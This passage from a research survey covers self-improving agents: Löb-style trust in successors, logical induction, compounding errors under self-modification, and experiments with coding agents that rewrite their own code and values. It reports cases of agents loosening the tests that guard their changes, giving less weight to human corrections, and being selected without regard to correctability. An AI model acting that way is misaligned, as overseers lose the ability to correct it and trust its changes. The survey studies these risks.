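Weaver also suggests counting layers of assertibility. "It is assertible that G is assertible", for example, has two layers. Agent 1 acts if it can prove that its act makes G assertible with κ1 layers, Agent 2 does the same with κ2 layers, and κ1 = κ2 + 1. Trusting Agent 2's proof adds one layer, which gives Agent 1 the κ1 layers it needs. Three agents could use 3, 2 and 1, but an endless chain can't be numbered this way, because whole numbers can't keep decreasing forever without going below zero. Weaver therefore leaves the numbers without definite values, which is consistent because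 any finite part of the chain could have ordinary values. He admits this solution is nonstandard, but thinks the problem probably has no standard solution as it stands.

### Belief without introspection

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows how Löb's theorem also causes trouble for the standard logics of belief, which philosophers and game theorists use to model rational agents. These logics usually assume positive introspection, meaning that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. This assumption corresponds to one of the three conditions behind Löb's theorem. The logics meet the other two as well, so the theorem applies to any agent that can think about self-referential sentences. The logics also assume that the agent never believes a contradiction.

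1. Let C be a contradiction. The agent never believes C, so "if I believe C, then C is true" holds trivially.
2. The agent believes everything its logic proves, so it believes the statement in step 1.
3. By Löb's theorem, it believes C.

Ahrenbach avoids this by dropping positive introspection. Ahrenbach must also drop negative introspection, the principle that an agent that doesn't believe something believes that it doesn't, because it would reintroduce positive introspection. In their place, one of Ahrenbach's two logics requires that an agent believe something only if, as far as it can tell, it might know it. The other logic has a slightly weaker requirement.

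An agent in these logics can believe something without believing that it believes it. That is easy to accept in a person, but it offers little to an agent that acts on formal proofs. If such an agent's system proves a statement, the proof's existence is a checkable fact of arithmetic, so any reasonably strong system proves that fact too. The logics also describe a single agent's knowledge and beliefs, so someone would still have to extend them to an agent choosing its successor.

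### Probably right

An agent that weighs probabilities doesn't need its successor to be right every time. Suppose that exactly one of two repairs will work, and the agent gives repair A a 60% chance and repair B a 40% chance. It could build a successor with time to study the problem. It expects this successor to pick the working repair 90% of the time, whichever that is. If a working repair is worth 1, choosing A now has an expected value of 0.6 and delegating has an expected value of 0.9. The agent can delegate without knowing which repair the successor will pick, as long as it is ready to change its mind. If the successor picks B, the probability that B works rises from 40% to about 86%.

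*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason in this way. Armstrong didn't prove that such agents tile.

The example assumes the 90%. To trust its own later reasoning, an agent needs probabilities for statements about its own probabilities, and self-reference causes problems here too. Consider the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half". An agent with exact knowledge of its probabilities would contradict itself whatever number it chose. Christiano and colleagues proved in 2013 that an agent can still know its probabilities to within any margin of error, however small. For example, if its probability for a sentence is strictly between 0.59 and 0.61, it can be certain of that. However, no computer can calculate these probabilities. *Self-Reference in Large Language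 Models* (2026) describes this approach as a partial workaround.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) presents a computable method, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. Its probabilities act as prices for bets that pay 1 if a statement is true. By definition, no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

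This implies a kind of self-trust. Suppose the inductor kept pricing statements at 0.5 when their later prices would predictably be above 0.8. A trader could buy at 0.5, sell later and gain at least 0.3 each time, without limit. The inductor must therefore eventually stop doing this. In the long run, conditional on its later probability for a statement being above some level, its current probability for that statement is at least about that level.

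The theorem applies only in the long run, which is a serious limitation because it doesn't establish how soon the trust becomes reliable. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. The result covers only the inductor's own later self, which runs the same algorithm for longer, while a successor might run a different one. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a mentor's page on the site of a research training program, Demski is now studying when one inductor should trust another. In this model, one inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy and the other represents the progress of AI.

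### Good enough and best

Agents 1 and 2 act on any proof that they will reach their goal, so they are satisficers, which look for a good enough option rather than the best one. When Demski and Garrabrant surveyed the subject in 2019, results on Vingean reflection covered only limited kinds of decision procedure, such as satisficing.

Delegating to a successor is easier to justify for a satisficer than for a maximizer. Suppose a satisficer counts any outcome worth at least 5 as good enough. If it can trust its successor to take only acts worth at least 5, then building the successor is also good enough. A maximizer has to compare building the successor with everything else it could do. If it already knows of an act worth 7, a guarantee of at least 5 gives it no reason to delegate. It needs to know that the successor will also consider that act and will pass it up only for something better.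 It also has to compare the successor with every other one it could build, and there may be no best one, as with the pieces of Eve's apple.

Expected value allows these comparisons, and Demski and colleagues use it to sketch basic tiling results for maximizers that follow several versions of updateless decision theory. A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to relax the assumption that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows everything that follows from its beliefs. A logically omniscient agent would not need Vingean reflection.

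The note covers the case where the agent is slightly wrong about what its later self will find best. If the error is at most ε (epsilon), it doesn't grow when it carries over to the final comparison, so no self-modification can look better than staying the same by more than ε. With an error of 2, an agent that values staying the same at 100 might still be tempted by a change that seems to be worth 101.5. The temptation disappears only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, uniformly over the situations a self-modification could lead to.

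### Tests instead of proofs

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* replaces complete certification of a successor with approximate trust over a limited period. It concludes that results such as Löb's and Rice's theorems limit self-improvement but don't rule it out. An agent can gain approximate trust by testing the successor, although the tests it chooses may miss some of the successor's behavior.

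Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives a small example with a learner that wants to know when it can do without its teacher. The teacher answers 0 or 1 for any number, using some rule about the number's last three binary digits. The possible rules include these two:

| Number | Last three binary digits | Rule 1: is exactly one of the last two digits 1? | Rule 2: is the first of the three digits 1? |
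|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

A learner that has asked about 3, 5 and 6 can't tell the two rules apart, and may get 1 wrong. If it asks about 3, 5 and 1 instead, the three answers are enough to be certain about every number. It can know this only because it knows what form the rule must take. Lu proves that no general procedure can extract this kind of knowledge from arbitrary programs.

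A learner can also take a long time to become certain. In one of Lu's experiments, only 1% of the inputs were drawn from the full range of cases. A learner that required certainty, and took its questions as they came, dismissed its teacher in 5% of 600 trials. A learner that accepted an error rate of up to 2% dismissed its teacher in 91%, and its average error rate at dismissal was about 0.3%.

When a successor will go on to change itself, evaluators must also decide what to test. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code, producing a branching tree of versions. Other researchers had developed the branches whose agents scored highest on programming benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement. Their alternative draws on the biologist Julian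 Huxley's concept of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 50% and its descendants reach 52%, while another scores 45% and its descendants reach 60%. The second agent is the better one to build on, despite its lower score.

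## When the estimated gain is wrong

A test score is an estimate, and an agent that adopts whichever version of itself scores highest will tend to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose an agent writes ten new versions, all exactly as good as the present one, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average. With 100 versions, it will be about 5 points too high. If switching causes a loss of 1 point, the agent expects to gain about 2 points by adopting the highest-scoring of the ten versions but actually loses 1.

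Now suppose the versions really differ, and their true quality also has a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner of ten will then score about 4.4 points above the average, but only half of that lead is real. An agent that knows how noisy its tests are can correct for this by halving every lead before acting on it. Expected value requires something like this correction because it depends on how good versions with such a score are on average. The agent could also test the winner again on new tasks, since the luck that helped it win won't carry over.

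### Small errors that compound

An ideal agent that starts with an optimal policy never replaces it with a worse one. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) compares four slight imperfections in the same model. The agent may make slightly suboptimal choices, or it may choose perfectly but have slightly wrong utilities, slightly wrong beliefs or too strong a preference for early rewards.

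The table applies their formulas to an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, for which no future is worth more than 10. In the last row, the correct factor is 0.99, so a future can be worth up to 100.

| Imperfection | Size of the error | Most it can cost at first | Most it can cost 30 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | Within 0.1 of the best | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Wrong utilities | Up to 0.01 per step | 0.2 | 0.2 |
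| Wrong beliefs | Probabilities off by up to 0.01 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Too much discounting | 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 87 | 87 |

Only the first kind of loss grows. At the first step, the agent counts a loss that begins 30 steps later at only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of its size. An agent that accepts anything within 0.1 of the best may therefore install a successor whose loss is 2.4 by then. The loss after *t* steps can reach 0.1/0.9*ᵗ*, up to the maximum of 10.

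In the worst case, a chain of successors works perfectly for 44 steps and then earns nothing forever. The first agent values this loss at only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10 = 0.097, which is within its margin of 0.1, so it accepts the plan. An agent that couldn't modify itself would apply the margin again at step 45, see that it was about to lose 10, and keep working. By then, the self-modifying agent has handed control to a version that no longer applies the margin. Reducing the first agent's margin to 0.01 would delay the collapse by only about 22 steps.

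Losses can also go unnoticed because they are unlikely. If a successor would earn nothing after an observation that has a 1% chance of coming next, this flaw lowers the agent's expected value by only 0.01 × 9 = 0.09.

The other three agents choose optimally by a mistaken standard. Each successor must also be optimal by that standard, so the agent's goals and beliefs don't get worse. The loss doesn't grow, but it can still be large, as the last row shows.

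How much the growing loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care as little about later rewards as the agent does, they lose at most 0.1 by their own measure. Tětek and colleagues are more worried about the case where designers care about the long run but have the agent discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Their results describe the worst case and assume that nobody corrects the agent along the way. They leave open whether an agent that could reason precisely about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself.

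### Gains that destroy the ability to learn

A change can raise an agent's utility exactly as predicted and still do harm if that utility reflects only the agent's current evidence. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study a learner that changes itself whenever it can prove that doing so will immediately raise its utility on its current evidence.

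In one of their examples, the learner has to label points on a line as positive or negative. It uses a polynomial, a curve that can bend more often the higher its degree, and labels each point by whether the curve is above or below zero there. A curve of degree 19 can match any set of labels on 20 points. If somebody chose the labels by tossing a coin, the learner could get all 20 right but would get only about half of any new ones right. Raising the degree never makes the fit to the existing examples worse, so a learner that looks only at the fit can't tell when the degree is too high.

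The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. The learner has a general guarantee of learning if some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever their source, for it to very probably come close to the best rule available. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that the learner keeps this guarantee if and only if the VC dimension of all the rules it could ever reach, taken together, is finite.

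Limiting the flexibility of each version separately isn't enough. A learner that can switch between endlessly many versions may be able to fit anything, even if each version can express only one rule.

To show that self-interested changes can lead a learner across this boundary, Wang, Dorchen and Jin also assume that the learner can always find a change that adds flexibility without hurting the fit, and that its utility includes a bonus for flexibility itself. With 20 examples, a learner that cared only about fit would have no reason to go beyond degree 19, but by then it would already be too flexible to learn anything from them.

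They propose that a learner accept a change only if it passes two tests:

- Every rule the new version can express belongs to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is below a cap that depends on the amount of data.
- The new version beats the old one on separate validation data by more than measurement error could explain.

Suppose measured error rates could be off by up to 3 percentage points, and each change must bring a real improvement of at least 1 point. The new version then has to measure at least 7 points better, because the old version may be 3 points better than it looked and the new one 3 points worse. The error margin applies to every rule in the capped family at once, so it still holds when the learner picks the best of many candidates or reuses the same validation data. Each change lowers the true error rate by at least 1 point, so a learner with an error rate of 30%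 can make at most ten changes if the best rule in the family has an error rate of 20%.

A learner that can edit these tests may have reason to loosen them, since they block changes that would raise its utility. Wang, Dorchen and Jin say the tests therefore need protection, either by keeping them fixed or by applying the same cap to any changes in them. They don't claim to have solved the regress this starts.

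Their theorem is about guarantees that hold for every source of data, and learning can still succeed without one. Large neural networks often do well on new examples despite being far more flexible than such guarantees allow. The theorem also assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true for an agent whose actions affect what it sees. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a later paper by the same three researchers, describes a learner that gradually gives less weight to human corrections but the same weight to task rewards, so it can keep improving at its tasks.

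### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite would help before making it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* says such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, and introduces a system of the same name that tests each change instead. Its agents are programs that use a language model to write code. They can edit their own code, but the language model stays the same.

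The system keeps an archive of agents. At each step it picks a parent, produces a modified child, tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it works well enough. According to He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, the choice of parent favors agents with high scores and few children. If neither agent has children, one that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 20%. Once the better agent has nine children, the two are about equally likely to be chosen. Weaker agents therefore still get chosen sometimes, in case their descendants turn out better. The agents can't change the archive or the way parents are chosen. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) leaves lifting that restriction to future work.

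In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a page about a system it helped develop, Sakana AI reports that the system raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, from 20.0% to 50.0%. Its score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

By November 2026, such systems were starting from a higher level and ending much higher. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, compared three of them on 60 tasks from a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. All started from an agent that scored 60.0%:

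| System | Final score | How it decides what to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | By each agent's own test score |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | By the test scores of an agent's descendants |
| ELITE | 85.6% | By inspecting the code, without test scores |

Ren and colleagues' ELITE makes several separate changes to the same parent. A language model then reads the results, identifies which changes complement or conflict with each other, and writes one new version that combines the compatible ones. Automatic checks make sure the new version runs, and performance collapsed when the researchers removed them. Nobody tests how well the new version solves tasks until the process is over. ELITE took about a ninth as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The systems' final scores are within two tasks of each other, so they are weak evidence of which system is best.

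A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it is working on a task.

### Do failures direct the changes?

When the Darwin Gödel Machine modifies an agent, it usually picks one of the agent's failed tasks at random. A language model reads the record of that failure and proposes an improvement, and a coding agent carries it out. If this works as expected, the modified agent, or child, should be especially likely to solve that task. One check used the system's public logs to compare the chosen failure with the parent's other failures. Since the choice was random, the child should be equally likely to solve any of them if it made no difference which one the model saw.

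Of 145 modifications, 12 repaired the chosen failure, compared with an expected 16.4 if the choice made no difference. The repair rate was 8.3% for the chosen failures and 11.6% for the others, a gap that could be due to chance. If choosing a failure had doubled its repair rate, the data would very probably have shown it. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let agents edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

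The failures may still have been useful evidence, because the system requests improvements that aren't specific to the failed task, and a change that helps with every task equally would show no effect in He's test. But the changes weren't especially good on average. A typical one in the main SWE-bench run fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

To explain how the score rose from 20% to 50%, he simulated the run, assuming that some changes help and others hurt, with no effect on average. The best simulated agent typically reached 51%, in a range from 37% to 65%. When every working child replaced its parent regardless of score, the simulation reached 24% and the real system 23%. Keeping the changes that happened to score well is therefore enough to explain the rise, although other things may have contributed. The gains were also largely real, because children inherited about two-thirds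 of their parents' measured advantage.

He did find one benefit of self-modification. When agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. The original agent's rate fell as the agents it edited became less like it. Self-editing gave the system more candidates to choose from, but He found no sign that better agents made better changes.

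He then ran experiments in which small language models revised their own written instructions after seeing a question they had got wrong and its correct answer. Here the failure clearly did direct the change. In the first experiment, 14 of 27 revisions fixed the question shown, compared with an expected 7.6. But the average score over 180 questions fell by 19 percentage points. The average revision corrected about 10 wrong answers and made about 44 correct ones wrong, often because the model had rewritten a line that kept its answers short and in the right format.

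Revisions did better, raising the average score by 5.4 points, when He had planted mistaken rules in the instructions so that many failures had the same cause. Even so, the model sometimes misdiagnosed its failures. One planted rule required it to write numbers as words, which the scoring counted as wrong. In 6 of 12 cases, the model said it had failed by not following this rule, although it had followed it. None of the 12 revisions solved the problem.

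In a second set of experiments, He tested the revised models on new questions. Eight rounds of revision with selection raised accuracy by about 14 points on instructions with a planted mistake, but brought no average gain on instructions without one.

A system that adopts changes one after another needs a guarantee that the repairs outweigh the damage. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out when this guarantee is possible. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks and a change fixes a quarter of those, for a gain of 10 points. If the change alters performance on the other 60% by no more than 10 points on average, the overall loss from those tasks is at most 6 points, so the agent gains at least 4. If the agent fails only 10% of its tasks, fixing a quarter of them gains 2.5 points. Under the same limit, the loss on the other 90%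 could reach 9 points, so the change could leave the agent as much as 6.5 points worse off.

A rule that always assumes the largest permitted loss can't approve any changes once the agent's success rate is high enough. With a permitted change of 10 points and a measurement error of 2, that threshold is about 89% of tasks. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses can raise the threshold, but smaller gains can take more and more testing to confirm.

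### Selection without a forecast

An agent that reasons about its own expected value forecasts what a change would do, scores the forecast by its present goals and compares it with staying the same. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine don't have to do this. A language model proposes a change, and a program outside the agents' control uses a score chosen by the designers to decide whether to keep the result. A simulation by He shows that this can work even if nobody can tell in advance which changes are good.

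It also avoids the dispute about counterfactuals. If the designers tested each version on Newcomb's problem, with a reliable predictor that examined the version first, selection would favor the one-boxers, and nobody would have to decide what a two-boxer would have won by choosing differently.

But trial and selection needs a place where bad versions can fail harmlessly. About half of the attempts in the main SWE-bench run produced no working agent, a failure rate that would be fatal to an agent with only one copy of itself to change. Selection also responds only to what the tests measure. If a change made an agent less willing to accept correction but left its score the same, the tests would give no grounds for rejecting it, whereas an agent that valued being correctable could count this against the change. The Huxley-Gödel Machine of Wang and colleagues also relies on test scores, so it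 has the same limit. ELITE comes closer to choosing by forecast, since it decides what to keep by reading the code, although it doesn't assign a value to each version.

### Agents that edit their own values

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave short statements of values to coding agents that used the language model Claude Opus 5, and had them improve a program over 15 sessions. An "openness" statement favored bold changes over safe ones, while a "conservation" statement favored proven approaches. Two other statements expressed ambition and concern for others. For comparison, some agents got irrelevant text of similar length, and others got a sentence saying they had no values.

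Across six tasks, agents with the openness statement did better on average than agents without values, and agents with the conservation statement did worse. On one task, a problem from a programming contest, Liang and colleagues then let agents rewrite their values in every session. There were ten runs for each statement:

| Starting values | Average score with fixed values | Average score with editable values |
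|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The gap between the best and worst of the six groups shrank by two thirds. Agents that started with helpful values lost some of the benefit, and agents that started with unhelpful ones recovered some of the loss. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since the highest and lowest of six averages would probably move closer together if the experiment were repeated with nothing changed. The revised statements also grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task.

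These agents didn't protect their values the way Omohundro would expect an agent to protect its goals. But the statements were mainly about how to work, and the agents' task, scoring method and safety rules stayed fixed. An agent aiming for a high score has good reason to rewrite advice that hinders it. The openness agents rewrote advice that was helping them, which lowered their scores by nearly 15,000 points on average.
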